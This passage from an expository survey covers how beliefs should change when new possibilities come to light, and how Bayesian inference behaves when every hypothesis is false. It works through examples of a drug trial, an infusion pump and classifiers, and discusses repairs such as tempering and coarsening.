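People in the original model always act as if their current list is complete, even if it has repeatedly proved incomplete. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) changes this by adding a consequence called "none of the above". Its example compares an established medication with a new one that did better in tests. Each can succeed, fail or have an effect nobody can yet describe. That makes nine states, five of which include an unknown effect of at least one medication. A patient can give these five states a positive probability, and can fear the unknown effects or look forward to them. Such a patient might bet that the new medication is more likely to succeed but still take the old one. An observer could infer from these two choices that the patient worries about side effects nobody has described.

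When the patient discovers a new effect, the probability ratios stay fixed within the group of fully described states and within the group of states that include something unknown, but probability can move between the two groups. Suppose the groups have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The patient may decide that less remains to be found and move 0.06 of the 0.1 to the newly described states. Or the patient may think that as much remains as before, keep 0.1 for the unknown, and take the probability of the newly described states from the 0.9. A discovery can even increase the sense of ignorance, as Karni and Vierø think the discovery of DNA's structure did.

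These probabilities represent how the patient is willing to bet. Nothing in the model ties them to the number of side effects that remain undiscovered. "None of the above" would not have covered the second drug, because the designers had already listed harm as a consequence but had missed one of its causes.

### Where the ratio rule goes wrong

The ratio rule can fail when the new possibility affects some of the old ones more than others. Suppose a nurse knows that a trial assigns each patient a drug by tossing a fair coin. She thinks heads means drug A and tails means drug B, so she gives each drug a probability of 0.5 for a given patient. Then she hears of drug C for the first time and realises that patients whose coin landed tails might be getting it instead of B. She gives this a probability of 0.2.

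The ratio rule keeps A and B equal, at 0.4 each. But a patient gets drug A exactly when the coin lands heads, so the nurse would have to assign probability 0.4 to this patient's coin having landed heads. She knows the coin is fair and has learned nothing about how it landed, so the sensible probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

The example also gives reason to doubt Karni and Vierø's assumption linking preferences before a discovery to preferences after it, since the nurse's preferences are consistent at each stage. Before hearing of drug C, she was indifferent between a bet paying a dollar if the patient got A and one paying a dollar if the patient got B. Neither bet pays if the patient got C, so the assumption requires her to remain indifferent after hearing of it, yet the bet on A is now clearly better.

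A defender of the ratio rule could apply it to heads and tails instead, which would keep them equally likely and let B and C share the probability of tails. But the nurse used to treat "tails" and "drug B" as the same possibility. Now that tails could also lead to drug C, she has to decide whether "tails" or "drug B" keeps the old probability, and the rule doesn't determine which. If she keeps both ratios, heads to tails and A to B, the probability of C has to be zero.

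Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. She thinks we have to consider the attitudes people already have towards propositions they are unaware of. Steele and Stefánsson also reject the general rule, but they defend a more restricted principle, according to the abstract of a talk by Stefánsson at Stockholm University. In a later talk there, he summarized their joint view: there are hardly any general rules for responding to awareness growth. He added that rationality does strictly limit how people can expect themselves to respond to growth they foresee.

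In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) answers Mahtani's cases by separating two stages. A person first revises what they are aware of, then extends their beliefs to the revised set of possibilities. Roussos argues that the ratio rule belongs to the second stage, and that nobody can state it properly without a theory of the first. In the nurse's case, the first stage would have to settle whether the old possibility "tails, so drug B" corresponds to "drug B" or to "drug B or drug C".

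Pettigrew asks whether the standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule can be extended to awareness growth, and de Canson lists him among those who reject the ratio rule. Romanovskiy agrees that the ratio rule has exceptions but would keep it as part of a general procedure for revising beliefs. This seems reasonable as long as somebody checks each time whether the new possibility affects the old ones unequally. That check requires knowledge of the subject, which the rule can't provide.

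### Whether the catch-all was there all along

De Canson defends the orthodox Bayesian view, on which the space of possibilities never changes and covers everything that could be true. On this view, the person with the wrapped book always had a third possibility, "something else". When they hear of short stories, they split it into "short stories" and "something else again", so all awareness growth is refinement. De Canson describes it as a gain in discernment, because the person can now tell apart possibilities they used to lump together.

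De Canson argues that people can sometimes judge how probable "something else" is, contrary to a familiar objection. If a book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it may well be neither a novel nor a collection of poems. Ordinary propositions can also be just as hard to judge. Someone who knows two physics theories only by name understands them no better than "some other theory".

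She also denies that the catch-all is something added to leave room for future ideas. Anyone who assigns a probability to "a novel or poems" must also assign one to its negation, which is the catch-all.

The nurse could have reasoned this way from the start, giving 0.5 to heads with drug A, 0.3 to tails with drug B, and 0.2 to tails with some other drug. Hearing of drug C would then have split only the 0.2, and her probability for heads would have stayed at 0.5. This removes the counterexample, but only if she had already reserved the right amount of probability for tails with some other drug.

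Romanovskiy, replying to a 2020 version of de Canson's argument, objects that people often don't consider a catch-all. Someone wondering which of three restaurants they will be taken to may provisionally assume that those three are the only options, giving them a total probability of one. They can drop that assumption when a fourth restaurant comes to mind. Romanovskiy traces the disagreement to what the space of possibilities is meant to represent. De Canson's space seems to cover everything relevant to a person's whole life, while Romanovskiy's covers only the question at hand.

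Michael Strevens, another philosopher of science, has suggested that anyone who leaves out the catch-all is committed to betting at terrible odds that no new theory will turn up. Romanovskiy answers that offering the person this bet would make them think of the catch-all, and they could then refuse the bet.

De Canson shows that a catch-all can have a reasonable prior, but its likelihood is still missing. The friend's tastes make "something else" probable, but we can't infer much from them about how heavy such a book would be, so weighing the parcel may not help. If the pump's designers found that one in ten earlier pump models had omitted an important cause of harm, they would have a reason to give the catch-all a prior of 0.1, but they would still have no way to update that prior on the trial.

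### Reusing the pump's trial records

Suppose again that the pump harmed three of 1,000 patients in the trial, and that the designers began with equal weights on their two harm rates. The trial result favours the rate of 0.001 over 0.01 by about 8.3 to one, so they forecast about two harmed among the next 1,000 patients. Then someone names the second drug. If the designers apply the ratio rule to the outcomes "harm" and "no harm", and split each outcome by drug use, their forecast stays at about two, but the pump harms about 61 in deployment.

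They could instead apply the rule to their hypotheses, treating the two old rates as rates for patients who don't take the second drug. The rule then keeps the odds at 8.3 to one, which is right if the drug makes no difference. But in fact 1% of trial patients take the drug, and their harm rate is 0.2. With those figures, the two hypotheses imply overall rates of 0.00299 and 0.0119, and the trial result favours the lower one by about 122 to one. The correct odds depend on how many patients took the drug and what happened to them, which the trial didn't record.

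Starting again from the trial data, without the ratio rule, doesn't solve the problem. The designers now have many new hypotheses to consider, including these four:

| Trial patients taking the drug | Harm rate without it | Harm rate with it | Overall rate in the trial | Overall rate if 30% take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00299 | 0.00299 | 0.00299 | 0.00299 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.0209 | 0.00299 | 0.00697 |
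| 1% | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.00299 | 0.0607 |
| 0.5% | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.00299 | 0.1204 |

All four hypotheses give the recorded outcomes the same probability, so the trial can't change the odds between them. But their predictions of how many of 1,000 patients would be harmed in deployment range from 3 to 120.

Suppose the trial's records had included one more column, showing that ten patients took the drug and that two of them were among the three harmed. The trial would then have favoured the third row of the table over the first, in which the drug is harmless, by more than 1,800 to one. The designers may still be able to find out who took the drug from pharmacy records or stored blood samples. If not, they need data from new patients.

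The ratio rule and its proposed replacements, like Sterkenburg and de Heide's convergence result, apply only after someone has named the new possibility.

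## Where does Bayesian updating settle when every hypothesis is false?

If nobody thinks of the second drug, the pump's designers will keep updating the weights of their two harm rates, 0.001 and 0.01. Both rates are wrong, but their weights must still add up to one, and with enough patients nearly all the weight usually ends up on one of them. Under fairly general conditions, that is the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the process that generates the data.

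### Measuring the distance from the truth

Let P be the true distribution of an observation and Q the distribution that a hypothesis gives it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. For each outcome, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its true probability and the probability the hypothesis gives it. One then averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by how often it really occurs. The result is zero if Q matches P exactly and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives probability zero to something that can happen. In the logarithmic loss used earlier to compare forecasters, the divergence is the average extra loss per observation from forecasting with Q instead of P.

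A pump patient has only two possible outcomes. With a true harm rate p and a hypothesised rate q, the divergence is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]. In natural logarithms, this gives:

| | Divergence of the 0.001 hypothesis | Divergence of the 0.01 hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial (true rate 0.00299) | 0.00129 | 0.00342 |
| Deployment (true rate 0.0607) | 0.191 | 0.060 |

The nearer hypothesis is 0.001 in the trial and 0.01 in deployment, so which one is nearer depends on where the data come from.

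### Why the weight piles up on one hypothesis

Suppose the observations x1 to xn are independent. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds of Q1 against Q2 by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. In logarithms,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [Q1(xi) / Q2(xi)]

By the law of large numbers, the average term in the sum approaches its expected value under P. Since log(Q1/Q2) equals log(P/Q2) − log(P/Q1), that expected value is D(P‖Q2) − D(P‖Q1). After n observations, the posterior odds are therefore roughly

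prior odds × exp(n [D(P‖Q2) − D(P‖Q1)])

The nearer hypothesis gains on the other exponentially, however bad both of them are.

In the pump's trial, the gap between the divergences is about 0.0021 per patient. If the designers start with equal weights, the expected log-odds in favour of 0.001 are about 21 after 10,000 patients, which corresponds to odds of about two billion to one. By then the pump has harmed about 30 people. If the rate were 0.001, the chance of 30 or more would be about one in four million. The designers become almost certain of a hypothesis that fits their records badly, because Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and the other one fits even worse. They now expect the pump to harm about 10 of the next 10,000 patients, but it would harm about 30 at the trial rate and about 600 at the deployment rate.

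These figures are averages. The log-odds after 10,000 patients have a standard deviation of about 13, and in about 4% of such trials the pump harms 40 or more patients, enough for the posterior to favour 0.01. With 40,000 patients, the chance that the posterior favours 0.01 falls below one in a thousand.

Suppose the pump now goes into ordinary use and the designers keep updating. The log-odds shift in favour of 0.01 by about 0.13 per patient, so the odds come back to even after about 160 patients, of whom the pump has harmed about ten. A larger trial would slow the response to the change, so if the trial had been ten times as large, this would take about 1,600 patients, with about a hundred harmed. The designers eventually settle on 0.01, a sixth of the rate of harm in deployment.

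### What statisticians have proved

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up within a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set may contain several hypotheses, and the posterior need not settle within it.

This can happen when two hypotheses tie. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only hypotheses are normal distributions with the same variance and means of −1 and 1. Both are equally far from the truth. If they start with equal weight, their log-odds are twice the sum of the observations so far, which wanders up and down with no trend. After 100 observations, there is about an 82% chance that one hypothesis has more than 99% of the weight. But neither fits better in the long run, and the weight will keep switching between them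 for ever. The pump's designers would have the same problem if the trial rate were about 0.0039, where their two divergences are equal.

Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended such results to much richer models, such as those whose hypotheses are smooth curves of any shape. Their theorem requires independent observations from one unchanging distribution, a nearest hypothesis with a finite divergence, and a prior that puts enough weight on hypotheses that are almost as near. The class must also not be too complex, which they measure by how many convex sets (sets that contain every mixture of their members) it takes to cover the hypotheses at a given distance from the nearest one. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin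 (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the condition on the prior's weight holds but isn't enough on its own.

People who fit a curve to data often assume that the errors around the curve are normally distributed, though what they want to know is the curve itself. Kleijn and van der Vaart show, as a consequence of the theorem, that under their conditions the posterior can still converge to the right curve when this assumption is false.

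Many real observations depend on earlier ones, such as repeated measurements of one patient. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, drops the assumption of independence. He instead takes the log of the ratio between the data's true probability and its probability under each hypothesis, and assumes that this log-ratio, averaged over time steps, converges as data accumulate. The limit is the hypothesis's divergence per time step. Under some further conditions, a hypothesis's posterior weight shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence minus the smallest divergence in the class.

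The further conditions are needed because a rich class may include hypotheses under which the data seen so far repeat forever. Like the tailored hypotheses that cause problems for open-minded Bayesians, these fit the past perfectly but predict badly, so they must start with very little weight. How small that weight must be depends on the true process as well as the prior, so a reasoner can't check these conditions by looking at the prior alone.

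Shalizi also proves a limit on the forecasts' long-run error. The squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how much two distributions differ) between the forecast and the true distribution of the next observation is at most the smallest divergence in the class. For the pump's trial, the forecast harm rate must eventually be between about 0.0004 and 0.008. But the limit applies only to the process that generates the data, so a forecast that meets it in the trial can still be far too low in deployment.

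### Good forecasts from false hypotheses

Shalizi's main example shows that a reasoner can forecast well while being wrong about the structure of the process. The process produces zeros and ones, and the ones always come in runs of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains, in which the probability of the next digit depends only on a fixed number of previous digits. No chain can track whether a run of ones is odd or even so far once the run is longer than its memory, so every hypothesis is false. Chains with longer memories approximate the process more closely, and the posterior keeps moving towards them without settling on any particular chain. The forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But every chain gives some probability to the sequence 010, which can never occur, so the reasoner is always wrong about whether that sequence is possible.

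A reasoner who settles on one hypothesis can also forecast worse than one who keeps a mixture. The pump's trial rate lies between the designers' two rates, and a mixture with 78% of the weight on 0.001 and 22% on 0.01 would match it. But Bayesian updating converges to the nearest single hypothesis, not the nearest mixture, as Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) emphasise in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*. They prove that a reasoner who moves only a fraction of the way to the Bayesian posterior after each observation converges to the nearest mixture, provided the fractions shrink at a suitable rate.

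In their illustration, diet affects sleep and both affect health, but in all of the reasoner's hypotheses, diet and sleep are independent. No single hypothesis can reproduce the correlation between them, but a mixture can. Mixing can therefore make up for some structure that the individual hypotheses lack, as long as the data keep coming from the same source. The pump's 78–22 mixture would forecast the trial perfectly, but its forecast for deployment would be too low by a factor of twenty.

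### Narrow intervals that miss

Suppose the designers allow every constant harm rate from 0 to 1. The posterior is now a curve over rates, and it narrows as patients accumulate. If the model is correct and suitably smooth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the rate that makes the data most probable. The curve's width matches how much that estimate varies from one sample to another. A 95% credible set is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Under these conditions it also has 95% coverage, meaning that if many people repeated the study, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true rate.

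*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) extends the theorem to false models. The posterior still approaches a normal curve that narrows around the nearest parameter value, but its variance can differ from that of the maximum-likelihood estimate. With one parameter and n observations, the posterior variance is approximately 1/(nV), where V measures how sharply the divergence curves upwards around its minimum. The variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately S/(nV²), where S is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for a single observation. The two variances agree when S equals V, which is true if the model is correct but generally not if it is false. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) proves the result without the usual smoothness assumptions, for models whose log-likelihood is concave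 in the parameter.

In a simple example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a model assumes that measurements have an unknown mean and a variance of 1, but their true variance is σ². The nearest value of the mean is the true one, so the posterior has the right centre. Its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on each side, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 2, the interval contains the true mean about 67% of the time, and if σ is 10, about 16%. If σ is one half, it contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time and is wider than it needs to be. None of these percentages depends on n, so a larger sample doesn't correct them. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior but generally don't fix a badly chosen model.

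The second drug could have the same effect on the pump. Suppose doctors prescribe it to all 20 patients in 1% of wards and to nobody in the others. The overall trial rate is still 0.00299, and the posterior still centres there. But the harm now comes in clusters, and the variance of the number of patients harmed is about 3.5 times the variance under the model. In a large trial, the designers' 95% interval would contain 0.00299 only about 70% of the time. Statisticians can widen such intervals, for example with tempered posteriors, which give each observation less than its full weight. But a wider interval would still be an estimate of the trial rate, and the deployment rate is twenty times higher.

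### When the nearest hypothesis is poor or does not exist

The convergence theorems need the data to have stable long-run averages. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses two coin sequences to show how much this condition matters.

On the strictly alternating sequence, Laplace's rule settles on one half, the nearest bias. Whether that is a good approximation depends on the question. The rule predicts 500 heads in the next 1,000 flips, which is right. For any single flip it does no better than chance, although someone who had noticed the alternation would predict every flip correctly.

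When alternating runs of heads and tails double in length, the share of heads never settles, so no single bias is nearest. After the run of 1,024 heads, the rule predicts about 667 heads in the next 1,000 flips, but all 1,000 are tails. It keeps favouring heads for the first 683 of the 2,048 tails, and this stretch of wrong predictions doubles with each new run.

The reasoner could not detect this from its average logarithmic loss. The loss is about 0.693 per flip for the alternating sequence and moves between about 0.637 and 0.693 for the doubling runs, so the rule scores slightly better on the sequence where its forecasts never settle. Shalizi doubts that Bayesian updating can work at all when a hypothesis's past likelihood doesn't predict its future likelihood. The pump's move from trial to deployment is a single change after which past likelihood is no longer a reliable guide.

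### What "nearest" leaves out

If every hypothesis is false, a posterior weight can't be the probability that a hypothesis is true. Jewson reviews another interpretation, due mainly to Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, that doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. The Bayesian posterior is the distribution of weight over the hypotheses that minimises the sum of the average logarithmic loss on the data and the divergence from the prior. On this interpretation, updating is reasonable if logarithmic loss is a good measure of how bad an error is.

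For the pump it is a poor measure, because it weights errors by how often they occur in the data. Suppose somebody has added the second drug to the model, the trial records who takes it, and two false hypotheses remain. Each is wrong by a factor of ten about one group of patients:

| | Harm rate without the drug | Harm rate with the drug | Divergence in the trial | Predicted harm per 1,000 in deployment |
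|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0 | 61 |
| Too low for patients on the drug | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0030 | 7 |
| Too high for everybody else | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0067 | 67 |

Only 1% of trial patients take the drug, so a wrong prediction about them adds little to the divergence. After 10,000 patients, the expected log-odds are about 37 in favour of the hypothesis that predicts 7 harmed patients per 1,000 in deployment. The rejected hypothesis predicts 67, close to the true figure.

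The divergence also doesn't depend on how serious an outcome is. Suppose a treatment gives 10% of patients a rash and kills 0.1%. One hypothesis has the right death rate but puts the rash rate at 15%. Another has the right rash rate but puts the death rate at 0.01%, ten times too low. Their divergences are 0.0109 and 0.0014 respectively, so after 1,000 patients the odds are typically about 13,000 to one in favour of the hypothesis that underestimates deaths.

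Rare events can still dominate the result if a hypothesis gives them almost no probability. If the second hypothesis put the probability of death at one in a billion, its divergence would be 0.0128 and updating would favor the other hypothesis. Jewson explains that the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability a model assigns to what happened approaches zero, so removing one outlier, or slightly changing how a model treats extreme values, can lead to very different conclusions. The result in this example would be the same if the treatment caused a headache instead of death.

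Errors about cases that never appear in the data don't count towards a hypothesis's divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) note that several hypotheses can be equally near the truth because they differ only where no observations fall, so the posterior can't distinguish between them. If the pump's trial had excluded everybody on the second drug, for example, a hypothesis in which the drug is harmless and one in which it harms every patient could have had exactly the same divergence. The odds between them would then have stayed at their prior value, however many patients enrolled. Which cases appear in the data can also depend on the reasoner's actions. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto's *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners who choose an action, observe its consequence and update, and whose actions sometimes never converge.

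## When do false models lead to bad predictions and decisions, and what repairs exist?

The posterior concentrates on the KL-nearest hypothesis only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, a reasoner can keep predicting badly even though the class contains a much better hypothesis.

### A perfect record by luck

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, constructed a problem in which this happens no matter how much data arrives. A classifier is a rule that gives each example one of two labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". The reasoner has an infinite list of classifiers. One good classifier mislabels, say, 20% of examples, and each of the others mislabels 30%. To apply Bayes' rule, the reasoner turns each classifier into a hypothesis by assuming that it is equally likely to mislabel any example.

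The bad classifiers are always right on 40% of examples, the easy ones. On the other 60%, each is right half the time, independently of the rest. After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, a bad classifier has a chance of only about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ of a perfect record. But the list is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ classifiers will have a perfect record. The theorem covers priors that fall slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for the k-th classifier, so this lucky classifier's prior is about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The good classifier has made about 200 mistakes, and even with the best-fitting error rate it gives the observed labels a probability of only about 2⁻⁷²². The lucky classifier's posterior probability is therefore higher by a factor of around 2¹⁰⁰, although it will mislabel 30% of new examples.

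Both exponents grow in proportion to the amount of data, so the gap between them widens. The posterior never stops moving from one lucky classifier to another. If the bad classifiers are slightly worse than chance on hard examples, the result also holds for predictions that average over the whole posterior.

The good classifier, which has an error rate of 20%, is the hypothesis closest to the true environment in KL divergence, and its prior can be any number below one. If it were exactly true, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem would guarantee convergence. It is false because the other classifiers' answers also reveal the label, since they are right whenever they all agree.

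Grünwald and Langford also show that if the best classifier's error rate is μ, the Bayesian's long-run average rate of mistakes is at most the binary entropy of μ, −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ). For a best rate of 1%, that is about 8%. The failure also requires a very rich class of hypotheses. With a finite list, the Bayesian would eventually settle on the good classifier. Adding every mixture of hypotheses to the class would also restore convergence, but possibly to a distribution that classifies worse than the best single classifier.

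Another rule succeeds with the same prior and data. It chooses the classifier with the smallest value of

training error + √[(ln(1/prior) + ln m) / 2m]

where m is the number of examples. With a prior of 0.1, the good classifier scores about 0.27 in the example above, and the lucky one scores about 0.46. This rule makes no assumption about how mistakes are distributed over examples, which is where the Bayesian hypotheses went wrong.

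Grünwald and Langford argue that people use Bayesian inference on false models all the time, because a modeller often has no idea what process generates the noise. This is their answer to an objection they expected from Bayesians, that the method was never meant for false models.

### Easy points that cause overfitting

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports similar trouble in ordinary regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other variables. In the main experiment, four variables affect the outcome, and the candidate models use between 0 and 50 variables. Every model assumes normally distributed noise with constant variance. In reality, each data point depends on a coin toss. On heads, every variable and the outcome are exactly zero, and on tails the outcome has noise with a variance of 1/20. The candidate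 models include one with the correct weights, so only the assumption about noise is wrong.

Over the first 100 data points, the squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times the lowest possible, averaged over 30 runs. The posterior favoured models with too many variables, and its predictions were overconfident. The predictions eventually improved, but this took much more data with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayesian predictions were very good with either number of variables.

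The zeros lie exactly on the correct regression line, but they make overfitting raise the likelihood more. Suppose a model fits 40 irrelevant variables to 100 data points. If all the points are noisy, this removes about 40% of the squared error and raises the log-likelihood by about 26. If only 50 points are noisy and the rest are zeros, it removes about 80% and raises the log-likelihood by about 80. The estimated noise variance is then much smaller, which also makes the zeros more probable.

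Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to the posterior spreading over many overfitted models. The average of these models can have a lower logarithmic loss than the best single model, so Bayesian updating does well by that measure even though its predictions have a large squared error. The two researchers call their data "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed to learn whether real data behave like this.

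### Nearby models with opposite conclusions

A model can be very close to the truth and still give bad estimates. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove that if observations are continuous and measured finely enough, an arbitrarily small change to a model can move the posterior estimate to either end of the range that the model allowed beforehand. They use a standard sense of closeness, in which a change is small if it barely alters the probability of any event.

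In their example, a reasoner wants to know the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1, and has seen one observation, 0.5. Model A has a parameter θ, whose values from 0 to 1 are all equally likely beforehand. As θ rises, the distribution shifts from near 0 to near 1. Given the observation, the estimated mean is one half. Model B is almost identical, but for every θ below 0.999 it divides the probability density by a billion in an arbitrarily narrow interval around 0.5. Only values of θ above 0.999 now make the observation at all likely, so the estimate jumps to nearly one. A mirror-image model would give an estimate of nearly zero.

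One objection is that nobody would choose model B without having seen the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that sensitivity analysis, which examines how much a conclusion varies over a set of priors, always uses the data to find its worst cases. They also argue that any model that can learn from data is exposed to this instability. If every hypothesis gives the data the same probability, the posterior is stable only because it always equals the prior. In one of their examples, the highest estimate that any permitted prior can give before the data arrive is 0.5. If hypotheses may give the data anywhere from half to twice a reference probability, the highest estimate afterwards is 0.8, and if the factor is ten instead of two, it is about 0.99. They concede that such worst-case bounds aren't the only measure of robustness. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous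 World* (2013) shows that the problem can persist when the reasoner has specified a large but finite number of a distribution's moments, such as its mean and variance.

Later work measures the difference between models in another way. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) compares the log-likelihoods that models give to the observed data, averaging the difference over the prior. If the log-likelihoods differ only slightly, so do the posteriors. Models A and B are far apart by this measure, because their log-likelihoods differ by about 20.7 for almost every θ. But the guarantee weakens as the overall probability of the data under the model falls, which usually happens as data accumulate. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, prove that the growing sensitivity is not just a weakness of the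 bounds. For changes to the prior alone, *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) proves stability under large changes as well as small ones.

These results help a reasoner who has grounds to think its likelihoods for the observed data are nearly right. Brittleness is not the main concern for the infusion pump, because its records have only two possible outcomes, harm or no harm, and Owhadi and colleagues agree that Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. The pump's forecasts fail because the harm rate rises from 0.003 in the trial to 0.061 in deployment, which is not a small change by any of these measures.

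### When the reasoner's actions choose the evidence

A reasoner who acts can also stay wrong because its actions determine what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a stable state for such reasoners. Each follows a strategy that is optimal given its beliefs, and gives weight only to the hypotheses that best fit the data its strategy produces. The best fit is again the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which now depends on the strategy. Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the models are correct.

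Suppose a hospital uses another pump, whose designers assumed that harm is always ten times as common at the high setting as at the low one. They considered two hypotheses, and both are false, because contaminated tubing harms 1% of patients at either setting:

| | Harm rate at the low setting | Harm rate at the high setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
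| Truth | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The high setting shortens a patient's stay by one day, and a harmed patient stays 50 days longer. The high setting is therefore better by one day per patient. If the hospital uses the low setting, it sees a harm rate of 0.01 and becomes confident of Hypothesis 2. It then expects the high setting to add 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 days per patient through harm and save only one, so it stays with the low setting. Its forecasts are perfect, but it loses a day per patient forever, because only patients at the high setting could provide evidence against Hypothesis 2 and it never has any.

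If the hospital had started with the high setting, it would also have seen a rate of 0.01, but would have become confident in Hypothesis 1. It would then have expected 0.45 extra days of harm and one day saved, and would have kept the high setting. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria, and the starting weights determine which one the hospital is likely to reach. With a weight above about 0.14 on Hypothesis 2, it starts with the low setting and will usually stay there.

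### Giving the data less weight

One repair for overfitting is to make the posterior respond less to the data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 keeps the posterior equal to the prior. Values in between keep hypotheses that fit the data by chance from gaining weight too quickly.

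The right power depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen test SafeBayes, a method that selects the power from the data. For each power on a list, it updates on the observations in order, scoring its forecast of each one before seeing it. The score is the average logarithmic loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, instead of the loss of the averaged forecast. A spread of bad models therefore scores badly even if their average forecasts well. SafeBayes then uses the power with the lowest total loss.

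In the regression with the zeros, SafeBayes needed about twice as many data points to reach a given error as it did with constant noise. This is about the best one could hope for, since half the points carry almost no information. Choosing the power by ordinary Bayesian methods failed badly. A 2012 theorem guarantees that a version of SafeBayes that averages all the posteriors so far concentrates on the nearest hypothesis. The theorem assumes independent data from one unchanging source, a prior with enough weight near the best hypothesis, and a limit on how much any two hypotheses can differ in the probability they give an observation. Grünwald and van Ommen call this last condition strong.

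Tempering doesn't help with the second drug. With η = 0.5, the designers' typical odds in favour of the 0.001 rate after 10,000 trial patients would be about 45,000 to one instead of two billion to one, which is less overconfident. But tempering halves the effect of each deployment patient on the log-odds, so it would still take about 160 patients to bring the odds back to even.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the idea that the recorded data are only approximately what the model would produce. Their coarsened posterior doesn't condition on the exact data, but on the event that data from the model would fall within some distance of the observed data. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) writes the resulting likelihood as

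L(θ) = P_θ(d(simulated data, observed data) ≤ ε)

where d measures the distance between two data sets and ε is the tolerance. If d estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ε has an exponential prior, this is approximately a tempered posterior.

More data can't separate two hypotheses that both lie well within a fixed tolerance. Suppose the pump's designers measure distance by the difference in harm rates and choose a tolerance of 0.008. Both of their hypotheses are within 0.008 of the trial rate of 0.00299, so in a large trial their weights stay near the starting values. With a tolerance of 0.005, only the 0.001 hypothesis remains. To allow for the move to deployment, the designers would need a tolerance of about 0.058, and the trial would then give them no reason to prefer either rate. Coarsening therefore assumes that the model's error is small and that its rough size is known. *Robust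 Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and Lai, 2026) reports that finding a suitable tolerance can require dozens of long computations. In the paper's experiments, coarsening was robust in many cases but failed in some simple ones, and the paper notes that it has no formal guarantee of correctness.

Jewson describes a wider family of methods, called generalised Bayes, which can replace the logarithmic loss with another loss function. For a treatment that can cause rashes and deaths, for instance, statisticians could score forecasts of each separately and give deaths more weight. The posterior then favours hypotheses that do well by that loss, which may not be the KL-nearest ones. But statisticians also have to set the scale of the loss, called the learning rate, because multiplying the loss by ten changes how concentrated the posterior is without changing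 which hypothesis it favours in the long run. Some methods choose the learning rate by aiming for intervals with the right coverage over repeated samples. A single learning rate generally can't give the right coverage for every parameter at once, so other methods adjust the shape of the likelihood directly.

Recent work gives some of these methods a firmer basis. Jewson cites a 2025 result by Agnoletto and colleagues, who derive tempering by specifying only the mean and variance of the outcomes in a regression, instead of their full distribution. Marusic and colleagues, also in 2025, formalise Bayesian versions of estimators that limit the influence of outliers. Jewson calls the field new and fast-moving, and notes that nobody can rule out misspecification even in some very complex models.

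### Checking and expanding the model

Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), recommend testing the model itself, a step that is not part of Bayesian updating. The statistician fits the model, simulates new data sets from it and compares them with the real one. If the real data look unusual in some respect, the statistician investigates why and expands the model. In this approach, the posterior is a tool for working out what the model implies.

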